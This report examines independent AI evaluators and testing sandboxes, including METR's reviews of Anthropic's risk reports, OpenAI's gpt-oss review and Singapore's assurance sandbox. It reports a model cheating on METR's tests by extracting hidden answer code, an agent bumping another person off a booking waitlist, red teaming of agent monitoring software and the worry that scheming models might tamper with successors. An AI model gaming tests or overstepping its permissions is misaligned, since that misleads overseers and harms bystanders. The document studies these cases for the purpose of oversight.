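# Independent AI evaluators and testing sandboxes: their value for governance and their conflicts of interest

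## What independent evaluators and testing sandboxes are

Independent AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems by organisations that neither built nor deployed them. Testing matters more for AI than for most technologies because nobody can tell from a language model's design what it will be able to do. *Why Evaluate Large Language Models?*, from Georgetown University's technology-policy centre CSET, explains that these models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, and that researchers cannot easily forecast which tasks they will master.

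The developer, the company that builds the model, does most of the testing. Microsoft, for instance, has an internal team that attacks the company's own AI systems. Developers know their systems best, but they also want to sell them. Rumman Chowdhury, who then ran the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, complained at a 2024 workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves" (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

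A deployer is an organisation that puts an AI system to use, often one built on another company's model. It asks a narrower question, which is whether the system does the job the deployer needs done, and it usually tests only what any buyer can see. An employer buying a hiring tool, for example, has to decide whether it is worse to miss strong candidates or to let weak ones through, and choose its measure accordingly. This example comes from *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies.

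A third-party evaluator tests an AI system, or a developer's safety claims about one, and is neither the developer nor the deployer. An evaluator can meet this definition and still have a conflict of interest, which is a financial, personal or institutional tie that could bias its judgement or lead a reasonable outsider to think it could.

### Evaluation, audit, red teaming and methodology review

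An evaluation measures some property of a system. For example, OpenAI counted the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among the outside evaluations of its model GPT-5. The International Network's guidance describes how to run this general type of test. The evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly what ability it wants to measure, then chooses relevant questions and decides how to ask them and score the answers. It also has to draw out the model's best performance, which specialists call elicitation, because a poorly written prompt can make a capable model look harmless. If software grades the answers, the evaluator checks a sample of the grades against human judgement.

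An audit ends in a verdict, whereas an evaluation may end in a number. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Their closest example from AI is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of the evidence and reasoning in a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, but they also hold that auditing of the most advanced AI, in their full sense, does not exist yet. METR has been more cautious about the term. In the note *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said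 it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

In red teaming, a tester plays the attacker and looks for ways through a system's defences. In March 2026 METR published the results of an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Developers also red-team their own products, so red teaming is not always independent.

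In a methodology review, outside assessors examine the developer's tests instead of running new ones. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to retrain it into something dangerous to see whether a malicious user could. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment and expertise to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), their comments changed the final procedure, and the company published its reasons for rejecting the other suggestions. Reviewers can find flaws in an experiment's design this way, but they are poorly placed to find mistakes in how it was carried out.

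### Who the third parties are

Non-profit institutes do much of the best-known work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is funded by donations and measures how much work AI systems can do on their own. Apollo Research, which Brundage and colleagues also class as a non-profit, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend.

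Governments have their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release and have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Both countries belong to the International Network, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

Some companies sell AI testing as a service. Irregular assessed GPT-5's ability to carry out cyberattacks, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs test how well safeguards resist jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model ignore its restrictions. Other firms test the applications that ordinary businesses buy. In May 2026, Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing companies, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

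University groups mostly contribute methods and public comparisons. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produces the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, on which it has collaborated with OpenAI. At Carnegie Mellon University, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues built and tried out a prototype procedure for outside assessment, described in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026). They designed it to cover both how an organisation designs and deploys a system and the results the system produces, because few existing methods cover both.

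### What "sandbox" means

In computing, a sandbox is an isolated environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Evaluators use sandboxes to test AI agents, which can run commands and edit files as well as answer questions. The sandbox must prevent the agent from getting out and from finding the test's answer key inside.

An assurance sandbox is a programme that matches organisations with specialist testers to test an AI application. It grants no exemption from the law. Singapore has run one since July 2025, through a government agency and the not-for-profit AI Verify Foundation. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, the programme supplies no software environment, unlike a sandbox in the computing sense. The tester works on its own systems or the client's. The tester and client keep the results confidential but publish limited details of how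 they tested, and the client receives no certificate or regulatory approval.

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the trial of a product, sometimes with rules relaxed for a limited time. For example, a financial regulator might let a lender try an automated credit adviser on a few hundred customers, then use the results to decide how the ordinary rules should apply. Companies enter a regulatory sandbox partly to learn what the authorities will accept, whereas they enter an assurance sandbox to learn whether their application works.

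### What an outside test can be for

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit whose member firms develop frontier models, sorts outside assessments by their function for a developer: confirmation, robustness or supplementation.

Confirmation, as in the gpt-oss review, means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may re-run selected tests, most usefully where a model scored just under a danger threshold. It may check whether the tests measure the right thing, since a quiz on pathogens could mostly measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Or it may review the whole argument from test results to the decision to release, looking for faults such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

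Robustness assessments test whether a developer's conclusion holds when the assessor uses its own methods. Agreement between two different methods is better evidence than the same result from running one method twice. The Frontier Model Forum gives METR's and Apollo's work as examples of robustness assessments, and includes adversarial testing in the same category.

Supplementation fills gaps in the developer's staff. A company with few biologists may hire some to design a test or to try the model on realistic laboratory problems. OpenAI did something close to this for GPT-5, when it had a panel of experts work through their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. The Forum notes that such work serves more to add expertise or capacity than to evaluate safety claims. It improves the developer's testing but does not make it more independent.

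The scheme comes from the companies that commission the tests, and it reflects their perspective. The Forum leaves broader audits and regulatory compliance out of its report, and holds that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them. Brundage and colleagues focus on people outside the companies. They argue that a hospital or a government department cannot examine a frontier model itself, and that a credible shared assessment would spare each buyer the attempt. Insurers could also use one to price the risk. Buyers and insurers need to know what the assessor was free to examine and publish, which matters much less to a developer that wants advice.

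### One test, from contract to publication

Anyone may test a model that is already public. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports. It labels three of them "No company involvement", all on models from the Chinese families DeepSeek and Qwen, and the other twelve "Partnership". One of the partnership reports, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, is a useful example because METR was candid about the terms.

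METR (2026) worked under what it calls a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with other pre-release testers. These allow testers to use their work for non-commercial research, but require OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the contract. Most evaluators negotiate such terms privately and individually. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, is trying to set minimum operating conditions for all of them through its AEF-1 standard.

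**Scope.** METR used its own software tasks and tested what the model could do rather than whether its aims were sound, because it thought capability was the more important limit on catastrophic risk from current models. So METR helped decide the scope. But Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the scope and timing of assessments that use non-public information. A short timetable also narrows the scope, even if the developer doesn't ask for that. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers sometimes get days instead of weeks, and often share one usage-capped connection to the model.

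Many evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. METR got some deep access, meaning access to non-public material such as unreleased models, reasoning traces, training records, documents and staff. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI could have withheld any of this. An embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer's premises or systems for a period, goes further in principle. OpenAI announced a pilot of this with four organisations in November 2026, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

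METR takes no fee for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and tokens, the units developers use to measure model usage. It uses these for its research and engineering as well as for tests. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the result.

**Choice of staff.** A developer influences who does the testing by choosing which organisation to invite. It can then insist on security conditions that only some of the evaluator's staff meet. METR's account of the Sol test mentions no veto over individuals, but METR itself limits who knows about an unreleased model. Under the policy in its *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about the model, and they refer to it by codename. This guards against leaks but leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake.

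METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, roughly the length of task the model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. Sol cheated repeatedly, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. It was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40) when cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted as success, and 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) when those attempts were excluded. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

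METR still had to reach a conclusion, and it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models on software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-run trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence came from the company under test, which also decided which scores and internal incidents to share.

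OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. Contracts often give the evaluated company a redaction right, which lets it remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. OpenAI's legal power went further, because it could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says there was an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality and intellectual property, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. It still told readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight".

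Many readers never see the evaluator's own report, only the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The developer decides how much of the outside work to describe in the card. Some cards name the evaluators and summarise their findings. According to Brundage and colleagues, Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming who did them.

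## What outside testing has changed in practice

To tell whether an outside test changed a developer's decision, readers need to know what the evaluator found, what the developer did next, and whether it would have done the same without the test. Published reports usually cover the finding. Developers sometimes disclose their response, but they rarely give outsiders a way to judge what they would have done otherwise. The evidence therefore consists mostly of visible responses, plus a few cases that the parties documented unusually well.

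### How a test could change a decision

Outside evaluators can check claims about AI models that others can't. A regulator, or a company thinking of buying a model, can't confirm that it refuses to help with biological weapons without specialists, equipment and time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists such checks among the main benefits of third-party evaluators. The institute also judged the science too immature for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. An evaluator can refute the developer's claim by getting the model to help, but failing to do so after two weeks of trying doesn't prove that the model will always refuse.

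Evaluators can also find faults that the developer missed. For example, one might discover an attack that gets past a model's safeguards and report it so that the developer can defend against it. This kind of influence is the easiest to trace, because the evaluator can run the same attack again after the fix. But it depends on when the evaluator gets access to the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. Companies use their models internally long before they sell them, and a model with aims its developer did not intend could do damage inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator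 when it wrote the paper, but the point about timing is still right.

An outside test may also help the developer's own safety staff persuade colleagues to delay a launch, because those colleagues can't dismiss an outside report as the safety team's usual caution. The report helps more if the company has set a threshold in advance, because the argument is then about whether a result crossed it. The AI Security Institute hoped to define, before testing, which results would count as crossing each threshold. There is almost no public record of arguments inside companies, so outsiders can't tell how often a test has this effect.

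### The Belfer Center's count of company responses

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* is the broadest attempt so far to measure what companies do with outside evaluators' findings. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published it in November 2026 through the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse, the kind of finding that calls for a company to act. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a potentially credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Using the companies' frameworks makes it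 harder for a company to reply that the evaluators were worried about the wrong things.

They then looked for company responses to the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. A response counted if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The response also had to be proportionate to the risk. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%).

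The definition is strict because a looser one would credit evaluators with every safety improvement that happened to follow a report. But it means that a developer who fixes a fault without announcing it, or announces the fix without saying what prompted it, counts the same as one who ignores the report. Companies have reasons to keep quiet, because describing a repaired weakness can help attackers find a similar one, and crediting a critic is awkward. The 86% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of significant findings that companies ignored. The true share could be a good deal lower, but we can't determine how much lower from public documents.

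The study may also overstate the effect of outside testing, because a company may credit an evaluator for a change it had already planned, and a documented safeguard may not work. The sample includes only published findings, so it misses problems that a developer fixed in private and problems that it buried. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a contract with an exit clause can let the developer keep adverse findings from the public, in which case readers learn only that a review took place. Findings from the end of the sampling period also had only about three months to draw a response before the study came out. And because the study covers frontier models, it provides no evidence on whether deployers act on the results of assurance sandboxes.

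Governments did slightly better than companies, but on a looser test. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but binding action in only one case. These figures may understate the value of government testing, since researchers can't count what an institute tells ministers privately. Still, they suggest that evaluators should not expect a regulator to step in when a company fails to respond.

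The researchers also compared AI evaluators with established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI could borrow those industries' formal procedures for access, the company's response, fixes, and checks on whether the fixes worked. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a modest version that needs no new law. After an assessment, the developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, who is responsible for each, and by when, and would then report on its progress. If developers did this routinely, outsiders could learn something from a developer's silence, which they can't now.

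### The gpt-oss review

In 2025, after outsiders reviewed its attempt to fine-tune, or retrain, gpt-oss into a dangerous model, OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for declining the others.

This review was unusually useful because the comments arrived while OpenAI could still change the experiment and before anyone could download the model. Testing errors matter more for open models because a developer can't recall downloaded copies, whereas it can add safeguards to a model on its own servers whenever a tester finds a fault.

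The case also shows a gap in the Belfer Center's measure. The reviewers improved OpenAI's estimate of how dangerous gpt-oss could become, but on a plain reading of the definition this would not count as a response, because a better experiment is not a mitigation. Methodology reviews will tend to look ineffective by this measure, even when the developer takes most of the advice.

It is less clear whether the review affected OpenAI's decision to release the model, which was the decision that mattered to everyone else. The reviewers' comments may have made that decision better informed, or they may have refined the evidence for a choice the company would have made anyway. OpenAI adopted some recommendations, but that means little by itself, because a developer can accept the easy ones and decline the one that would have delayed the launch. The best protection against this is for developers to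 publish their reasons for each refusal, so that specialists can judge them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as a source of additional evidence for claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. That description fits the gpt-oss review, in which outside reviewers supplied criticism while OpenAI kept the power to decide.

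### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low. METR has twice reviewed the section on automated research and development, which covers the risk that AI systems take over research work, including building better AI.

The first concerned Anthropic's February 2026 report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a survey about the model's use, from which METR thought readers could learn little because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one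 missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of it.

METR wrote that if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

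METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second version of its review to cover the changes it anticipated. In that version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still held that the report, even with those changes, did not adequately support its conclusion. The outside review may have prompted corrections, but it came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which was already on the market.

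The second review, from November 2026, had higher stakes because it concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can reach this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration, and AI must be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling that came only from buying more chips would not count.

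In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR also received, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

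In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed overall that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by that date. The two organisations disagreed less about the facts than about how Anthropic had described them to the public.

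On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. The evidence that the review forced this disclosure is weak. An earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company might "imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic also relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, whereas METR's review concerned the models of July.

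None of this rules out METR's influence either. METR examined Anthropic's records and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October, so the company had plenty of time to hear METR's view before it amended anything. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he could have written that whether METR had persuaded him or he had reached them first.

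The effect on public knowledge is much easier to establish. Without METR, nobody outside the company could have compared the two versions of the August report and noticed that the public one was more reassuring. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) observed that METR's wider assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic led many readers to expect faster AI progress, though he changed his own forecast only slightly. He also quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read that assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Investors and legislators had more information in November than in August, even if no decision at Anthropic changed.

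### The objection that testing only lends credibility

A sceptic could still think that outside testing helps developers more than anyone else. On this view, a developer can cite a respected evaluator in its system card, reassure customers and politicians, and launch on schedule. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a poorly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Apollo Research, which earns its income from evaluations, concedes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

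The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* goes further and argues that evaluators do harm by moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to make advanced systems safe. The essay argues that caution should therefore be the default, and that a company should show its model is safe before proceeding. Once evaluators start testing for particular dangers, it becomes natural to treat a model as acceptable until an evaluator finds a problem.

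Brookings, a Washington research institute, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading developers had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations. The article asked how to make the evaluators' results useful. A company can get credit for announcing that it has let evaluators in before they have examined anything. Outsiders need a finding, with enough of the reasoning behind it to judge whether it is sound.

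METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report with very different amounts of information. For the section on automated research, it had extensive non-public data. For the section on misalignment, which concerns models acting on aims their developer did not intend, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They disclosed this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and called their review relatively lightweight. But a customer who hears only that METR reviewed the risk report will give both reviews the same weight.

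Even with the better-informed review, readers have to take a good deal on trust. METR could publish its main conclusions about research acceleration, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Still, outside testing has had some effect. OpenAI altered an experiment because outsiders criticised it. METR wrote that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that its August wording was less informative than it could have been. A company seeking a harmless endorsement would not have chosen either criticism. The Belfer Center's figures fit the sceptic's account, but they fit about as well with an industry that fixes problems without publicising the changes.

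The worry about the burden of proof is harder to answer, and the February review is its best example. METR found that Anthropic had failed to make its case, but accepted the conclusion on other grounds. This was a reasonable judgement about the risk, since METR had tested the model itself and had real evidence that the model could not do the work in question. But Anthropic faced no consequences for submitting a weak argument. An authority that placed the burden of proof on the developer would have sent the report back and asked for a better one before the model went on sale, but METR had no power to do this and has never claimed to.

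Fixed thresholds were supposed to help with this by setting the consequences of a result before anyone knows it. Anthropic's policy sets out plans for the stage the company has now reached, including recording critical AI-development work, looking for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems, and submitting its risk reports to external review. But Anthropic decides for itself when it has reached that stage. It did not have to act on METR's opinion in November that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. When it made its own determination five days later, it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

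## Sandboxes where organisations test AI applications before adopting them

A hospital might build an AI tool for summarising medical reports by taking another company's model, changing its instructions and giving it patients' records. The tool itself then needs testing, because the hospital would learn little from METR's reviews of Anthropic about whether the summaries are correct. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox introduces organisations like this to specialist testers, and has published enough about its work for outsiders to follow it step by step.

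### Why an application needs its own tests

An application usually combines a language model with instructions, filters and a connection to the organisation's own documents. The AI Verify Foundation's report on a 2025 pilot of the sandbox gives two reasons for testing the whole combination (AI Verify Foundation, 2025). One is context, since an invented fact does more damage in a hospital than on an internal helpdesk. The other is complexity, since everything attached to the model can also fail. An airport chatbot with an excellent model will still misdirect passengers if it looks up an out-of-date document.

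The developer's own tests give the deployer a rough guide to how often the model misbehaves, but they cover only the model as the developer released it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency that runs the sandbox with the foundation, warns that retraining a model for a particular job can weaken its safeguards.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a guide to testing applications built on large language models (LLMs). It recommends testing the final output first and then the components inside the application, because a correct answer can hide a fault. For instance, an application may retrieve irrelevant documents and still happen to answer correctly.

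The problem gets worse with AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent in Australia that was supposed to book a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had secured a place could have counted that as a success.

### How the Singapore sandbox works

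Any organisation that has built or deployed a generative AI application may apply. The application must be in live use or being prepared for it, and the test must concern the application itself, so a review of the organisation's policies does not qualify. The hosts also want to learn something new from each case. When the sandbox opened in July 2025, the AI Verify Foundation cited two examples: AI agents and industries missing from the pilot. A company with an ordinary chatbot in a familiar industry may therefore be turned away even if it needs the help.

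Testing firms must show that they can design tests and run them at scale. The hosts assess each application and introduce deployers to testers who suit their aims. The deployer chooses a tester after commercial discussions, and the two have three months to run the tests and write a case study.

The hosts charge nothing for guidance or introductions. The tester may charge a fee or work for free in the hope of winning a customer. In 2025 the hosts were working on a subsidy for part of the deployer's costs, and one of the conditions was that testing take place in Singapore. Regulators may observe, but any participant can refuse to have them there.

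The case study follows a fixed format. It describes how the application works, which risks the participants considered, how they tested for them, how they decided what counted as a good score, and how much effort it all took, but it doesn't report the scores.

For the tests themselves, participants can start from IMDA's starter kit, which is voluntary. Version 1.0, from January 2026, covers five risks:

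- inaccurate or invented answers
- biased decisions
- undesirable content, such as hate speech
- leaks of sensitive data
- vulnerability to prompts written to defeat the application's safeguards

A tester can look for bias, for example, by changing one attribute of a person in the input, such as gender, and seeing whether the recommendation changes. IMDA also wants tests for undesirable content and data leaks to check that the application still helps with legitimate requests, because an application that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly.

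Each organisation sets its own pass mark because, according to IMDA, a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a tool for general enquiries. IMDA asks organisations to document any change they make to a pass mark after testing and to base the change on evidence.

In October 2026 IMDA added a second kit, for agents. It covers the tools an agent used, the information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers on it, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

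### What the 2025 pilot found

The pilot ran from February to May 2025 and covered 17 applications and 16 testing firms. About half of the 33 participating organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions. Twelve applications served the organisation's own staff and five served people outside it. Sixteen of the 17 were already live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to a limited group.

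Many of the 17 pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. The pairs spent most of their time deciding what to test, which left little for running the tests. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Thirteen pairs struggled to find or create suitable test data. Public benchmarks were of limited use because they contain no questions about, for example, a particular bank's internal rules. In five cases, confidentiality, privacy or security restrictions hindered the testers.

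Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, entered an application that reads reports of colonoscopies and tissue samples. The application extracts eight facts, such as the number and size of polyps, and recommends follow-up according to American guidelines. The hospital hoped to eventually use it without a person checking every summary. The hospital already had an off-the-shelf program for scoring the summaries, but doubted that the scores matched expert judgement.

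SoftServe, a consulting company, replaced the single score with separate checks. According to the AI Verify Foundation's case study (2025), SoftServe compared the extracted facts with those medical experts had recorded, and then compared the recommendation with the experts' own. It also wrote the guidelines into a computer program to check whether the application's advice followed from them. The two organisations used about 100 anonymised reports and spent around 30 hours on the work.

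The partners kept the results confidential but shared some observations. The application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong, because different findings can lead to the same recommendation. Testing only the recommendations would have missed those errors. SoftServe's program also lacked some unusual cases, and the partners never ran a planned check on whether the experts' reference answers were consistent with the guidelines. They concluded that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and suggested using 1,000 to predict accuracy in practice.

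Another hospital could learn a lot from this about how to test a medical summariser, but not whether Changi's is safe to use.

### What a pass shows

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent conversations that represent real use, and the application fails in none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, so an application that fails in 1% of conversations would still pass the test about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 1%, which would mean up to about 100 failures a day for an application that handles 10,000 conversations a day.

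The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials can't establish that. A good approximation for the upper limit is three divided by the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day in 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 580 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
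| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. Tests of that size will expose an application that fails often, but they are much too small to show that failures are rare. Even a perfect score on Changi's 100 reports would have been compatible with an error rate of one report in 34. IMDA advises organisations to test more where the stakes are higher.

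IMDA also understates how many tests organisations need to detect rare failures. In a footnote to the starter kit, it says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. It took the figure from the pilot report, where a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI had used it. Testing with 10,000 prompts would have only about a 63% chance of revealing even one failure at that rate, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

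The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader catches every failure. Most pilot participants had trouble with the test data, and many used a language model as the grader, usually with some human checking. If a grader misses half of all failures, 300 conversations with no detected failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Deliberate attacks need separate tests, since an attacker will keep trying until something works and then use it repeatedly. The result applies only to the version tested. IMDA recommends retesting after any significant change, including a change of the underlying model.

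### Luxembourg's sandbox

The Luxembourg Institute of Science and Technology (LIST) has for several years operated a sandbox where organisations check AI models for bias, robustness and compliance with regulations. Its users include Banque Internationale à Luxembourg, the City of Luxembourg and the French developer Mistral AI, according to the University of Luxembourg's *New open-source tool accelerates testing for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2026). The university's announcement gives no results for any of them.

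In June 2026 LIST and the university released the AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator, a free tool that any organisation can use to set up its own sandbox. The user picks tests and datasets from a catalogue, and the software builds a test environment with a report generator and tamper-proof records for auditors. A bank can run all of this on its own computers, which avoids the confidentiality problems that some testers had in Singapore.

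But an organisation that picks and runs its own tests has no third-party evaluator. An auditor who later reviews the records can trust that nobody has altered them, but still has to ask whether the organisation chose the right tests. LIST's head of AI research, Francesco Ferrero, described the institute's original sandbox as proof that "rigorous, independent AI testing is achievable in practice". The tool makes rigorous testing easier, but independent testing still requires someone outside the organisation.

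### The American dispute over health laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal JAMA in January 2024, pointed out that the United States had no publicly available national mechanism for objectively evaluating AI models in health care. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit, set out to build a network of such laboratories. Its founding partners include hospitals, health insurers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Duke University described a plan to put the laboratories inside member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford.

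CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, argued that independent bodies should test health AI, as they do cars and aeroplanes. But the proposed testers and their backers also had interests in AI, so a start-up might have to show its product to an institution that had a competing product or ties to a competitor.

CHAI tried to deal with this through certification. Its draft rules, based on an international standard for testing laboratories, required laboratories to disclose their conflicts of interest with model developers. Healthcare Dive reported a stricter requirement, that laboratories demonstrate they had no conflicts. A hospital that develops its own AI could comply with a disclosure rule and still test its rivals' products, but a ban on conflicts would probably disqualify some of the institutions with the most medical expertise and patient data.

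*Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that four Republican members of Congress wrote to the Department of Health and Human Services in late 2024 to object to the plan. The argument became fiercer under the Trump administration. *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates* (Gizmodo) reports that in autumn 2025 the department's deputy secretary, Jim O'Neill, warned that CHAI could become a "cartel" and said people in the industry had told him start-ups felt obliged to join. O'Neill and the head of the Food and Drug Administration, Marty Makary, also accused the previous administration of handing regulation to CHAI and its "Big Tech backers".

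Anderson replied that CHAI has no regulatory power and that start-ups join to get to know their customers. About 700 of its 3,000 members are start-ups, and every company gets only one seat in a working group. This answers part of the complaint, but the founding partners, including the three technology giants, are also guaranteed seats on a board that advises CHAI's directors, and start-ups are not. Some critics have interests too. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with a health investment team, attacked the extra layers of review in an opinion article.

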